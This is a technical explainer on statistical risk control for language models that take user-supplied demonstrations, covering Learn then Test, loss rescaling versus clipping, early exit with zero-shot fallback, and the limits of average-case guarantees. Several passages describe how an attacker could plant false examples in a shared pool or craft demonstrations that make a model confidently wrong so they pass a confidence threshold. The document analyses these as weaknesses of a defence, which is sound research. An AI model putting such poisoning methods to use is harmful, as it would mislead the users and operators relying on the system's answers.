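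Learn then Test tests each threshold separately, so it doesn't need the risk to follow any particular shape, but the shape can affect how useful the result is. A fixed sequence that starts at 0.95 and works down would stop at 0.9 and never reach the safe threshold at 0.7. Bonferroni's correction would test both, with a stricter limit for each. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a compromise that starts several sequences at different points and divides $\delta$ among them. With four starting points and $\delta = 0.05$, each sequence would use a limit of 0.0125.

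Wynn and colleagues call Learn then Test "the only viable option" for this kind of risk. Two later papers weaken that claim by extending conformal risk control to losses that rise and fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof uses steadily falling losses only to make the procedure stable, which roughly means that one extra data point hardly changes the result. Stability then controls the risk, so the guarantee also holds for any other procedure that is stable enough, even if its losses don't steadily fall. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead limits how far the risk can exceed the target for any bounded loss. An operator may still prefer Learn then Test because it guarantees, with high probability, that a threshold is safe.

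### Losses below zero

The Hoeffding and Hoeffding–Bentkus formulas need losses between 0 and 1, but the context-aware loss is −1 when the examples help. Schuster and colleagues had the same problem when an early answer was better than the full model's answer. They clipped the loss, which means that they replaced negative values with zero:

$$\ell_{\text{clip}} = \max(0, \ell).$$

Clipping is safe because the clipped loss is never smaller than the real loss, so a limit on its average also limits the real risk. However, clipping makes a threshold that helps many prompts look no better than one that helps none.

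Wynn and colleagues rescale the loss and the tolerance instead:

$$\ell' = \frac{\ell+1}{2}, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon+1}{2}.$$

A harmful example now counts as 1, one that makes no difference as 0.5 and a helpful one as 0. The proof that this preserves the guarantee takes one line. Averages scale in the same way as the values they come from, so the rescaled risk is $R' = (R+1)/2$, and

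$$R' \le \varepsilon' \iff \frac{R+1}{2} \le \frac{\varepsilon+1}{2} \iff R \le \varepsilon.$$

If the test shows with probability $1-\delta$ that the rescaled risk is within the rescaled tolerance, the same is true of the original risk and tolerance. The proof also works when $\varepsilon$ is zero or negative. An operator could set $\varepsilon = -0.02$ to require that the system beat the zero-shot model by at least 2 points, which isn't possible with clipping.

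### A worked calibration

Suppose an operator has 2,000 calibration prompts and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.05$. At one threshold, the examples harm 240 answers (12%), help 280 (14%) and make no difference to the other 1,480. The average loss is $0.12 - 0.14 = -0.02$, so the system is 2 percentage points more accurate than the zero-shot model on these prompts.

After rescaling, the average loss is

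$$\frac{240 \times 1 + 1{,}480 \times 0.5 + 280 \times 0}{2{,}000} = 0.49,$$

and the tolerance is $1.05/2 = 0.525$. The simple p-value is

$$p = e^{-2 \times 2{,}000 \times (0.525-0.49)^2} = e^{-4.9} \approx 0.007.$$

This p-value passes a single test at $\delta = 0.05$, and it passes in a fixed sequence if every earlier threshold passed. It fails a Bonferroni correction over 20 thresholds, which requires a p-value of at most 0.0025. If the shares of harmed and helped answers stayed the same, the operator would need about 2,450 prompts to pass the correction. The Hoeffding–Bentkus version lowers the p-value to about 0.0025, almost exactly the Bonferroni limit.

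With clipping, the average loss is 0.12, more than twice the tolerance, so $p = 1$. If the examples really harm 12% of answers, the threshold would still fail with a larger calibration set, which would only make the estimate of that 12% more precise.

The two methods differ because they limit different quantities. Clipping limits the share of answers that the examples make worse, regardless of how many they improve. Rescaling limits the share made worse minus the share improved, so it allows 240 new mistakes alongside 280 corrections. That is a good trade for sorting film reviews. A hospital might not accept it, because a correct answer for one patient doesn't make up for a new mistake about another. Wynn and colleagues suggest clipping for applications where preventing harm matters more than keeping the gain.

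Rescaling also halves the margin by which the average loss falls below the tolerance, from 0.07 to 0.035 in the example. Hoeffding's formula squares this margin, so reaching the same p-value takes four times as many prompts as it would with the full margin. The test needs more prompts because the loss has a wider range, from −1 to 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the original losses gives the same p-value.

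Clipping can therefore do better when the examples rarely change the answer. The table shows the simple p-values for 2,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.05.

| Harmed | Helped | Risk | p-value, clipped | p-value, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 14% | −2% | 1 | 0.007 |
| 4% | 10% | −6% | 0.67 | 0.000006 |
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.00005 | 0.08 |

The clipped margin is $\varepsilon - h$ and the rescaled margin is $(\varepsilon - h + g)/2$, so the rescaled margin is larger whenever $h + g > \varepsilon$. With the simple formula and a tolerance of 5%, rescaling gives the smaller p-value if the examples change whether the answer is right on more than 5% of prompts, as long as the rescaled loss is below its tolerance. The Hoeffding–Bentkus version favours clipping more than the simple formula does, because it helps most when the average loss is near zero.

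The system in the bottom row always falls back, so its risk is zero by construction, yet its rescaled p-value of 0.08 fails at the 5% level. A fixed sequence that began with a very high threshold would stop immediately, even if lower thresholds had a clear gain. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is about 0.04, so the sequence can continue. Stricter tolerances need far more data. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the simple formula needs about 60,000 prompts to pass a threshold at which the examples never change an answer.

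A better p-value could reduce these numbers. In the worked example, 74% of the losses are exactly zero, but the simple formula makes the same allowance for chance as it would if every answer were either harmed or helped. An ordinary large-sample test that uses the measured variation would give a p-value below one in a billion, but it is only approximately valid. Jazbec and colleagues used a bound that adapts to the variation, allows negative losses and has a guarantee that holds for small samples. On CALM's summarisation task, it saved more computation than Learn then Test with clipped losses. They present the bound as an alternative to Learn then Test, but the two can be combined. The requirement that losses lie between 0 and 1 comes from the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula, and Angelopoulos and colleagues allow any valid p-value, so an operator could test each threshold with the adaptive bound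 and keep the correction for multiple tests.

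## What did the risk-control experiments find?

Wynn and colleagues tested their system on eight classification tasks and one set of reading questions. Average risk stayed below the tolerance on all nine, and the system ran far fewer layers than a version that clipped its losses. But on the reading questions, the fallback discarded only 3% of the misleading passages.

### The classification tasks

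In three of the eight data sets, the task is to label the sentiment of film reviews, financial news or tweets about feminism. Two more contain tweets about atheism and tweets that may be hateful. The last three involve sorting text by meaning. AG News has four kinds of headline, TREC has six kinds of question (such as those about a place or a number), and Unnatural is Halawi and colleagues' toy task about plants, sports and animals.

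Wynn and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a LayerSkip version of each. LayerSkip is extra training that improves the answers a model can give from its middle layers, so the comparison shows whether early exits work in models without this training. They averaged the results over 100 runs, each with a new random half of the data for calibration and the other half for testing.

With the original class names, the models often did at least as well without examples as with correct ones. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models having memorised the data sets. The researchers used arbitrary names instead, and this choice therefore created much of the gain that the system had to protect.

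### Average risk stayed within the tolerance

With an even mix of correct and permuted labels, the average risk was below $\varepsilon$ for every model, task and tolerance. Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with permuted labels in 5%, 10%, 25% and 90% of the prompts, choosing a new threshold for each mixture, and the risk again stayed below $\varepsilon$.

This confirms that the procedure works as proved. It is weaker evidence of protection against false examples, because a model with no protection could also pass on most of these mixtures. The table shows the risk, in percentage points, of always using the examples and taking the last layer's answer. The middle column uses the invented gain of 15 points and damage of 25. The last column uses the averages that Krishna Kumar measured for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a gain of 9.8 and damage of 16.7.

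| Prompts with permuted labels | Risk, invented values | Risk, Krishna Kumar's averages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −13.0 | −8.5 |
| 10% | −11.0 | −7.2 |
| 25% | −5.0 | −3.2 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 21.0 | 14.1 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, only the 90% mixture would clearly require protection in either column. The gain and damage will differ from these values on Wynn and colleagues' tasks, but when most prompts have correct examples, the gain on those prompts can hide a lot of damage on the rest.

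At the 90% mixture, the system has to act to pass, but it could do so by giving the zero-shot answer to every prompt, which has a risk of exactly zero. On the financial news data, Wynn and colleagues found risks of zero at small tolerances, which they interpret as the system defaulting to zero-shot. The rescaled method did this much less often than the clipped one, both when half of the prompts had permuted labels and when a tenth did.

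They also found that the rescaled method's risk was consistently closer to $\varepsilon$, which they consider an advantage because it makes the method less cautious. However, a system with a risk of 4% is 4 percentage points less accurate than the zero-shot model on the same prompts, so the operator could recover those points by deleting all the examples. Accepting a risk near $\varepsilon$ makes sense if it saves enough computation, or if the operator expects future examples to be better than those in the calibration set. An operator who wants the examples to improve accuracy needs a risk below zero.

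The averages also don't test the guarantee directly. The guarantee is that few calibration sets will lead to an unsafe threshold, but the plots show the mean risk over 100 runs and its standard error. If the mean were 4% and the standard error 0.1 points, the risk in individual runs would have a standard deviation of 1 point. If those risks followed a bell curve, about 16 of the 100 runs would exceed a tolerance of 5%. A guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ allows about five, apart from chance variation in the test half. Counting the runs above the tolerance would be a better check.

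### Fewer layers than what?

The rescaled method ran fewer layers than the clipped one at every tolerance that Wynn and colleagues tested. At a tolerance of 5%, it ran 53% fewer on average. On the reading questions, it ran up to 81.8% fewer.

These percentages compare two versions of the same system. The saving could be much smaller relative to an ordinary model, which runs all its layers once and never falls back.

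The meaning of the average 53% reduction in layers depends partly on whether the count includes the second, zero-shot run after a fallback, which Wynn and colleagues don't state. Their Llama models have 32 layers and can't exit before layer 16. If every prompt counted for between 16 and 32 layers, no method could run more than 50% fewer layers than another, so they must have counted some other way. Perhaps they counted a fallback as 64 layers, 32 with the examples and 32 without, or perhaps they counted only the layers in the second half of the model, where exits are possible.

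If a fallback counts as 64 layers, the rescaled method's saving over an ordinary model depends on how often the clipped method falls back. If the clipped method falls back on every prompt, it averages 64 layers and the rescaled method averages 30, only 6% fewer than the ordinary model's 32. If the clipped method averages 40 layers, the rescaled method averages about 19, or 41% fewer than the ordinary model.

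The number of layers is also a poor measure of running time. A layer takes longer to process a long prompt than a short one, and the zero-shot run leaves out the demonstrations. If the demonstrations make up 95% of the prompt, adding the zero-shot run doubles the number of layers but increases computation by only about 5%.

### Thresholds that keep the gain

Wynn and colleagues also looked for thresholds at which early exit lost no more than 5% of the gain from correct examples and still did better than the full model with permuted labels. On most data sets, early exit beat the full model with permuted labels across a broad range of thresholds, and at some of these it also lost no more than 5% of the gain.

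To test whether chance could explain these ranges, the researchers resampled the data many times and kept only the thresholds that met both conditions throughout the resulting confidence intervals. The ranges shrank, but some remained. In other cases, limiting the damage meant losing more of the gain.

This is the best evidence that early exit itself helps, because the comparison leaves out the fallback. However, the second condition is easy to meet. With the invented numbers, the full model scores 85% with correct examples and 45% with permuted labels, and the zero-shot model scores 70%. A threshold that gives 84.25% and 46% would meet both conditions, even though accuracy with permuted labels is still 24 points below zero-shot. On an even mix, this threshold averages 65.1%, so its true risk is 4.9 points, just inside a tolerance of 5.

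Early exit alone probably can't close all of that distance. When Halawi and colleagues removed every layer of GPT-J beyond the 16th, 58% of the gap between correct and permuted labels remained. If the Llama models behave similarly, even a system that always exits halfway through will follow some false labels.

### Misleading passages

The ninth task, SQuAD 2.0, pairs questions with short passages. Some passages contain the answer, while others only seem to, because people deliberately wrote questions that the passage can't answer. For example, a passage might state when a bridge opened, while the question asks when it closed. Wynn and colleagues use these misleading passages in place of false demonstrations. Their zero-shot baseline is T5-Large answering with no passage.

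SQuAD 2.0 gives no correct answers to the questions that its passages can't answer, so the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to write up to five acceptable answers to each. The results on misleading passages therefore depend on GPT-5's answers being correct. Some of these questions may also have no correct answer, such as a question about when a bridge closed if it never did.

When every token had to stay below the threshold, the system fell back to the zero-shot answer for 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. In the fallback cases with misleading passages, the zero-shot answer was better 71% of the time.

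So the fallback improved the answers to about 2.1% of the questions with misleading passages. The zero-shot model did better on about 20% of these questions at a threshold of 0.5, so the fallback seems to have caught only about a tenth of the cases where it would have helped. That would leave between 18% and 20% of the questions with a worse answer than the model would have given without the passage. These estimates are rough because the fallback rates and the 20% may come from different thresholds.

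If each answer is either right or wrong, the fallback could have reduced the risk on an even mix by at most 1.5 points. This limit assumes the fallback corrected every answer when it fired with a helpful passage and did no harm in any other case.

Helpful passages probably did much more to keep the average within the tolerance. At a threshold of 0.5, the zero-shot answer was better on about 20% of the misleading half and 2.5% of the helpful half, or 11.25% of all questions. Bringing the risk down to 5% requires the passages to correct the answers to another 6.25% of all questions, or one helpful passage in eight. T5-Large is a small model that can't have memorised most of the answers, so the share of helpful passages that corrected an answer is probably much higher.

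When 90% of the passages are misleading, a threshold of 0.5 would have a risk well above 5%, unless misleading passages also corrected some answers. The passages would make about 18% of answers worse, and the helpful ones could correct at most 10%. Wynn and colleagues report that they controlled the risk at this mixture too, so the calibration step must have set a different threshold or sent many more questions to the zero-shot model.

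The system measures only confidence, so it accepts a confident answer from a misleading passage as readily as one from a helpful passage. On SQuAD 2.0, it kept 97% of the misleading passages. In a summary for lay readers, Wynn and colleagues compare the system to "an emergency brake" that works when it detects that extra information is harming the output, which wrongly implies that it can detect harm.

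Early exit might have improved some answers based on those passages, but it has less opportunity to do so in T5-Large than in Llama. T5's encoder reads the passage, and its decoder writes the answer. In CALM, the earlier early-exit system, only the decoder stops early. If the SQuAD experiment works the same way, the encoder processes the whole misleading passage through all its layers before the first possible exit.

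Testing each part alone would show how much it contributes. One version would exit early but never fall back, and another would run every layer and fall back if the last layer's prediction wasn't confident enough. If the second version protected as well as the full system, early exit would mainly be a way to save computation.

### Choices that the results depend on

To correct for the models' bias towards certain labels, Wynn and colleagues used contextual calibration, a method from 2021. In its standard form, it has three steps:

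1. Keep the demonstrations but replace the question with something meaningless, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability that the model gives to each label.
3. Divide the label probabilities for the real question by these values, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives POS a probability of 0.7 and NEG 0.3 for the meaningless input "N/A", then 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.86 and 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes from POS to NEG because the model gave POS a lower probability for the review than for "N/A".

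This correction requires extra computation because the standard method needs another run whenever the demonstrations change. If every user supplies different demonstrations, each question could require an extra run through a long prompt. A count of the layers used to answer the question would not include that run.

The results also depend on the rule against exits before layer 16. The early layers were overconfident in all four models and on all eight data sets. When Wynn and colleagues allowed exits from any layer, no threshold let a model exit early while preserving performance. An operator using a different model would need to find that model's first usable layer before choosing a threshold.

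### Conditions that the experiments leave out

The models tested, Llama-2-7B (2023), Llama-3-8B (2024) and the older T5-Large, are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models may follow false labels more closely, as PaLM did in Wei and colleagues' experiments, or they may have higher zero-shot accuracy, which would make the fallback more useful. No other group seems to have published a replication by October 2026, so it's unclear whether thresholds that work can also be found for larger models.

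The answers are also short, with a single label for classification and usually a few words for SQuAD, whereas many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. An early exit on one token could change everything that follows, and low confidence in the middle of a calculation might mean only that several wordings would work. The every-token rule used for SQuAD would almost never trigger on such long text, because some words would be predictable.

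Permuted labels are also an easier test than an attack designed for the model. He and colleagues' synonym edits, which pushed Llama-2-7B's accuracy far below chance, disturb every layer, so the model might have no good middle layer to exit from. An attacker who knew about the threshold could also search for examples that make the model confidently wrong at layer 16.

The labels in each experimental prompt were either all correct or all permuted. Ordinary labelling errors produce prompts with one or two wrong examples among several right ones, which Wynn and colleagues leave for future work. These mixed prompts usually do less damage, but they may also lower the model's confidence less, so it's hard to guess whether the system would handle them better or worse.

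Finally, the operator needs access to the model's internal layers, but providers of closed models generally return only the final output, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. With those probabilities, an operator could still accept the final answer if the model's confidence was high enough and otherwise ask again without the examples. The same statistical test would apply, but without early exit, all the protection would have to come from this fallback.

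## What does the guarantee leave uncovered?

Learn then Test limits the average loss over prompts like those in the calibration set, which leaves room for large losses on some of them. Suppose that 90% of prompts contain good examples and gain 10 points over zero-shot, while the other 10% contain false examples and lose 60 points. The average loss is

$$0.9\times(-0.10)+0.1\times0.60=-0.03.$$

Overall, the system is 3 points more accurate than the zero-shot model, so with a large enough calibration set, it passes at any tolerance of zero or more. But its accuracy on the corrupted prompts might have fallen from 80% to 20%.

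### What the average allows

Let $G_\lambda$ be the gain that the system keeps on good prompts at its chosen threshold. If a share $q$ of the prompts is corrupted, the average loss on those prompts can be as high as

$$\frac{\varepsilon+(1-q)\,G_\lambda}{q}$$

without breaking the guarantee. With a tolerance of 5 points and a gain of 10, this comes to 20 points when half of the prompts are corrupted. When a tenth are corrupted, it comes to 140 points, which is no limit at all. The rarer the corruption, the less the guarantee protects the people who run into it.

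Clipping helps because gains on good prompts no longer offset harm on corrupted ones. If a fraction $q$ of prompts is corrupted, the limit on the average harm to those prompts becomes $\varepsilon/q$. With $\varepsilon$ at 5 points, the limit is 10 points when half of the prompts are corrupted and 50 points when a tenth are.

Wynn and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments. They chose thresholds on an even mix of correct and permuted labels, then plotted the risk for each kind of prompt separately. Even with clipping, the risk on prompts with permuted labels could exceed the tolerance.

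### When deployment differs from calibration

In the example above, the risk at a corrupted share of $q$ is

$$R(q)=-0.10+0.70\,q.$$

The system's risk stays within the tolerance of 0.05 until about 21% of prompts are corrupted. At 30%, the risk is 11 points. The operator's certificate doesn't show this because it is based on a calibration set with 10% corrupted prompts.

The risk also depends on the kind of corruption. At a share of 20%, the risk is 4 points if corrupted prompts lose an average of 60 points, and 6 points if they lose 70. An attacker with access to a shared pool can raise the risk both by planting more examples and by choosing worse ones than the operator thought to include.

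*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a general limit on such changes. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed threshold, the risk can rise by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new prompt distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The context-aware loss runs from −1 to 1, so its risk can rise by up to twice the distance. If the corrupted share grows from 10% to 30%, the distance is at most 0.2 and the limit is 40 points. The actual rise in the example is 14 points, so the limit is valid but too loose to help anyone with a 5-point tolerance.

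A modest change in the mix of questions can break a guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low. They set one threshold for science exam questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among the answers given. The calibration questions were split equally among easy, medium and hard. When half of the test questions were hard, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

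Most of these violations were probably small, since Qwen3-4B's average error rate was 9.9%. Salem and colleagues also defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which makes the shift especially difficult for a confidence threshold to handle. When they used another model's confidence instead, the figures were 31% and 36%.

Some trials would have failed without any shift. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate on an unchanged mix exceeded 10% in 11% of trials, although the method was supposed to allow this in only 5%. Salem and colleagues tested 100 thresholds and used the most permissive one that passed, without correcting for the number of tests. This is a more likely cause than the small calibration set, which they blame, because their bound is valid for small samples. They also measured errors on a finite test set, where the measured rate can exceed the limit by chance.

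Prompts can shift without an attack. When Salem and colleagues added an instruction to reason step by step, Qwen3-4B's error rate at the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Choosing a new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. A more formal wording hardly changed the error rate. An operator who edits the instruction would have to recalibrate to find out whether the edit raised the error rate.

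Calibrating on a mix with more corrupted prompts than expected is a simple precaution against a rising share. At a fixed threshold, risk changes linearly with $q$, so if corrupted prompts have the higher risk, a threshold that is safe at 50% is also safe at every lower share. However, this threshold is stricter and may discard more good examples than necessary when corruption is rare. Wynn and colleagues chose a new threshold for every mix they tested, so their results don't measure how well a threshold works after the mix changes.

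### Shared examples and wrong labels

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the calibration prompts are independent. Prompts that draw on a shared pool may not be, because one false example can affect every question that retrieves it. In the worked calibration with 2,000 prompts, the simple p-value was 0.007. If those prompts used only 200 sets of examples, and the ten questions sharing each set all had the same loss, there would be only 200 independent results and the p-value would be 0.61. This is an extreme case, but an operator whose prompts share examples should count sets of examples as well as questions.

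The guarantee also depends on correct calibration labels. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of them, the system became more cautious. Qwen3-4B answered 8.5% of questions instead of 84.9%, and no trial exceeded the error limit. A wrong label usually makes a correct answer look like an error, which raises the measured error rate.

The context-aware loss behaves differently. With two classes, a flipped label turns a harmful change into an apparently helpful one, and the reverse. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong at random, the expected measured risk is

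$$(1-2\eta)\,R.$$

When a tenth of the labels are wrong, a true risk of 6 points looks like 4.8 points, so an unsafe threshold can look safe under a 5-point tolerance.

Errors that the demonstrations share with the calibration labels are worse. If both came from the same reversed answer key, the test counts every answer that copies the mistake as correct, so it favours the thresholds at which the model follows the false examples most closely.

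### When the model is confidently wrong

A confidence threshold separates good examples from bad ones only if the bad ones leave the model less confident. Suppose good examples produce a confidence of about 0.90 and an attacker's examples produce 0.97. A threshold of 0.95 discards the good examples and keeps the attacker's. Lowering it to 0.85 keeps both, and raising it to 0.98 discards both.

If the calibration set contained the same attack, the test would detect the harm and reject the thresholds that let too much of it through. The test can't do this for an attack that the operator didn't anticipate. The attacker doesn't need to know $\lambda$, since any change that makes the false answer more certain helps it pass any threshold.

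A model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy even without an attacker. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on extracting names and data fields, answering questions, and choosing exam answers. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident on the tasks where they made the most mistakes.

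Kotte also measured how well different scores separated good outputs from bad ones, using AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. A score based on the margin between token probabilities had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.62 on seven of the eight data sets. Self-consistency, which measures how often repeated answers agree, did better on those seven, at 0.60 to 0.82. But self-consistency would offer little protection against false demonstrations, because every run uses the same ones and may repeat the same mistake.

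Confidence worked better in Salem and colleagues' experiments. On an unchanged mix of science questions, a confidence threshold reduced Qwen3-4B's error rate from 12.6% to 7.0% while the model still answered 85% of them. Confidence can be useful on ordinary prompts and still fail when someone tries to manipulate it.

### Testing the corrupted prompts separately

Salem and colleagues fixed the problem with hard questions by setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. No trial then exceeded the error limit with Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A fuller version, which also covers subgroups, reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama when the mix of questions was unchanged.

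This approach requires the system to identify which group each new question belongs to. Wynn and colleagues point out that a system can't determine in advance whether a user's demonstrations are correct, so it can't choose a threshold based on the type of prompt.

The system could use a single threshold that keeps the average risk across calibration prompts below one limit and the risk on the corrupted prompts alone below another. The operator can check both limits because they know which calibration prompts are corrupted. At deployment, the system applies the same threshold to every prompt, so it doesn't have to identify the corrupted ones.

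Wynn and colleagues leave subgroup control to future research, so this is an inference from related work. The closest precedent is *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), which limited the accuracy that a text classifier could lose to faster processing, both on average and within each true class. The classifier isn't given the true class of a new text, just as Wynn and colleagues' system isn't given labels showing whether its examples are false.

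To test two risks at once, they take the larger of the two p-values:

$$p(\lambda)=\max\big(p_{\text{all}}(\lambda),\;p_{\text{corrupted}}(\lambda)\big).$$

The labels here match the corrupted-prompt case. If either true risk is too high, its p-value falls to $\delta$ or below with probability at most $\delta$, and the larger of the two p-values can't fall that low more often. The operator therefore doesn't have to split $\delta$ between the two risks, but still has to correct for testing several thresholds.

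In one experiment on sentence inference, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues fixed the limit for the worst class at 15 points and varied the limit on average loss. When the average limit was strict, it determined which settings passed. As they relaxed it, the worst-class limit became the deciding one, and the average loss stayed well below its limit.

The same thing could happen with corrupted demonstrations. The table shows the risk, in points, at three thresholds. The values are invented and ignore sampling error.

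| Threshold | Good prompts | Corrupted prompts | Average, 10% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −10 | 60 | −3.0 |
| 0.90 | −6 | 20 | −3.4 |
| 0.99 | −1 | 4 | −0.5 |

A 5-point tolerance on the average allows all three thresholds. Adding a 5-point limit for corrupted prompts leaves only the last threshold, which gives up nine-tenths of the gain on good prompts. A 20-point limit would also allow the middle threshold, which has the best average, so limiting the loss on corrupted prompts need not sacrifice much accuracy. The operator has to decide how large a loss on corrupted prompts is acceptable.

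The second test also needs enough corrupted prompts. If 200 of 2,000 calibration prompts are corrupted, a clipped loss with a 5% tolerance passes a single Hoeffding–Bentkus test at the 5% level only if the examples harm at most three answers. If the true rate of harm is 4%, passing requires more than 2,000 corrupted prompts. These would be easy to make by permuting the labels in existing prompts, but the guarantee would then cover only permuted labels.

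### Reweighting and choosing the context

An operator who knows how the share of corrupted prompts will change can reweight the calibration set. To go from 10% corrupted to 30%, each corrupted prompt gets a weight of $0.30/0.10=3$ and each good prompt a weight of $0.70/0.90\approx0.78$. In the example from the start of this section, the weighted risk is

$$0.1\times3\times0.60+0.9\times0.78\times(-0.10)\approx0.11,$$

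which matches the risk calculated directly for a 30% share. The price is precision. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 2,000 prompts with these weights carry about as much information as 1,385 unweighted ones.

Reweighting can't cover a kind of corruption that never appears in the calibration set, because there are no examples of it to give more weight to. Salem and colleagues tested reweighting on a change of subject, applying a threshold calibrated on a mixed-subject exam to the science questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 29% of the science questions with the old calibration set and 38% after reweighting. Recalibrating on 500 labelled science questions helped far more, raising the share to 70%.

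Another approach is to choose what enters the prompt. In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) filtered the passages a system had retrieved for a question. They scored each passage for relevance, then used labelled passages to set a cutoff that keeps a new relevant passage with a chosen probability, such as 95%. At 95%, a filter based on text similarity removed 22% of the context and raised an F1 score for factual quality from 0.69 to 0.72. A stricter filter that kept at least 80% of relevant passages removed 53% of the context without significantly lowering the score (0.68).

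This guarantee protects the accuracy gain by limiting the rate $\alpha$ at which the system discards useful material, but it places no limit on $\beta$, the rate at which harmful material gets through. A false passage written to match the question could score as highly relevant. The guarantee also assumes that new passages resemble the labelled ones, so it too is vulnerable to distribution shift. Another language model supplied the relevance labels, and people checked a tenth of them, so the guarantee covers what that model labelled relevant.

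### What no method can guarantee

Kotte's paper, from June 2026, sets out when risk control can work for systems that may decline to answer. Let $\mu$ be the error rate if the system answers everything, and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable error rate among the answers it gives (not the false-alarm rate above). If the system answers a share $p$ of the questions, the total error is at most $\alpha p$ from those answers plus $1-p$ from the rest, so $\mu\le\alpha p+(1-p)$. Rearranging gives the smallest possible share of refusals:

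$$1-p\;\ge\;\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

A 72-billion-parameter model with a 24% error rate at extracting names had to refuse at least 15.6% of inputs to reach a 10% error target. On a set of open questions where smaller models averaged an 80% error rate, the minimum was 78%. Neither a better statistical test nor reweighting can lower this minimum. Reaching it requires a score that ranks errors perfectly, and real scores are far from perfect. Kotte's best method could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target.

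A system that can fall back on the zero-shot answer can always reach a context-aware risk of zero, but each fallback removes a loss of at most 1. If using every example has a risk of $\mu_c$, and early exits don't help, the system must therefore fall back on at least a share $\mu_c-\varepsilon$ of prompts to meet a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. In the example from the start of this section, $\mu_c$ is 25 points when half of the prompts are corrupted, so a 5-point tolerance requires fallback on at least 20% of all prompts. A system that falls back on only 3% can't meet that tolerance at any threshold.

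Kotte also tested thresholds on data sets other than the ones used for calibration. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each observed result still left 14 violations at all seven adjustment speeds. These were hard cases, since the models' error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%. Under a gradual shift, the adjustments reduced violations from 15 of 25 settings to one.

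As Kotte writes the adjustment rule, an error lowers the confidence needed for the next answer, so the system would answer more often after a mistake. This may be a misprint, since the rule helped under gradual shift, but it makes the failures on new data weaker evidence against adaptive thresholds.

The theoretical result doesn't depend on that rule. Kotte proves that if a system receives the right answer only for questions it answered, and the questions can change in any way, no procedure that ever answers can guarantee its error rate at all times. While such a system is refusing, it gets no information about whether the questions have become safe again. Control becomes possible if the system also receives the right answers to questions it refused. A monitor given these answers met the target on all 16 transfers, though the floor forced it to refuse at least a third of the inputs on each.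 On easier data, it answered 65% to 97% of inputs.

For demonstrations, full feedback means learning each question's true label and comparing it with the answers with and without the examples. An operator could get this feedback for a random sample of prompts by having people label them. Without labels after deployment, neither the fixed threshold nor the monitor can detect that the examples have become worse.

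### When zero-shot isn't a safe baseline

The guarantee is relative to the zero-shot answer. If the zero-shot model is wrong half the time, a system can be wrong 55% of the time and still stay within a 5-point tolerance.

This is most likely when only the examples define the task. Take the company that sorts its mail into "queue 3" and "queue 7", and suppose that its instruction doesn't explain the two. Without examples, the model is right 50% of the time. Say that it reaches 95% with correct examples and 5% with swapped ones. If a tenth of the prompts have swapped labels, using every example gives an accuracy of

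$$0.9\times95+0.1\times5=86\%.$$

The risk is −36 points, so a system with no protection easily meets the guarantee and would keep meeting it until half of the prompts were corrupted. The guarantee is therefore nearly worthless here, while each unnecessary fallback on a good prompt lowers expected accuracy by 45 points.

Wynn and colleagues avoided this problem by explaining their arbitrary labels in the instruction, so their zero-shot baseline depends on that explanation. A company whose categories are easier to show than to describe couldn't write such an instruction, and its baseline would be much weaker.

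The proof requires only a bounded loss measured against some fixed alternative, so the operator could replace the zero-shot baseline with a few carefully checked demonstrations. When its confidence was too low, the system would discard the user's examples and answer from the checked ones. This would be a better baseline for the mail company if outsiders couldn't edit the checked demonstrations and if those demonstrations suited each user's task. For the film distributor, whose labels mean the opposite of the usual ones, a general set of demonstrations would produce answers as wrong as the zero-shot ones.

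Tabular models need a substitute baseline because they cannot make predictions without labelled rows. An operator could use a small set of verified rows, or a simple model trained on them. Always predicting the most common class would also be safe from tampering, but a guarantee to do no worse than this baseline would be of little use to a bank if the baseline classified every applicant as a good risk.

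### An average or a worst case

Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the average case safer but gives no strong guarantees for particular worst-case prompts. They also warn that users may feel safer than they are. A worst-case certificate, such as one from voting over separate groups of examples, addresses a different problem.

| | Average-case guarantee | Worst-case certificate |
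|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How much accuracy do the examples cost on average? | Can changing up to k examples change this answer? |
| What the operator must assume | New prompts resemble the calibration prompts | The attacker controls no more than k examples |
| A new kind of false example | Not covered | Covered, up to k examples |
| Whether the answer is right | Covered on average, relative to the baseline | Not covered |

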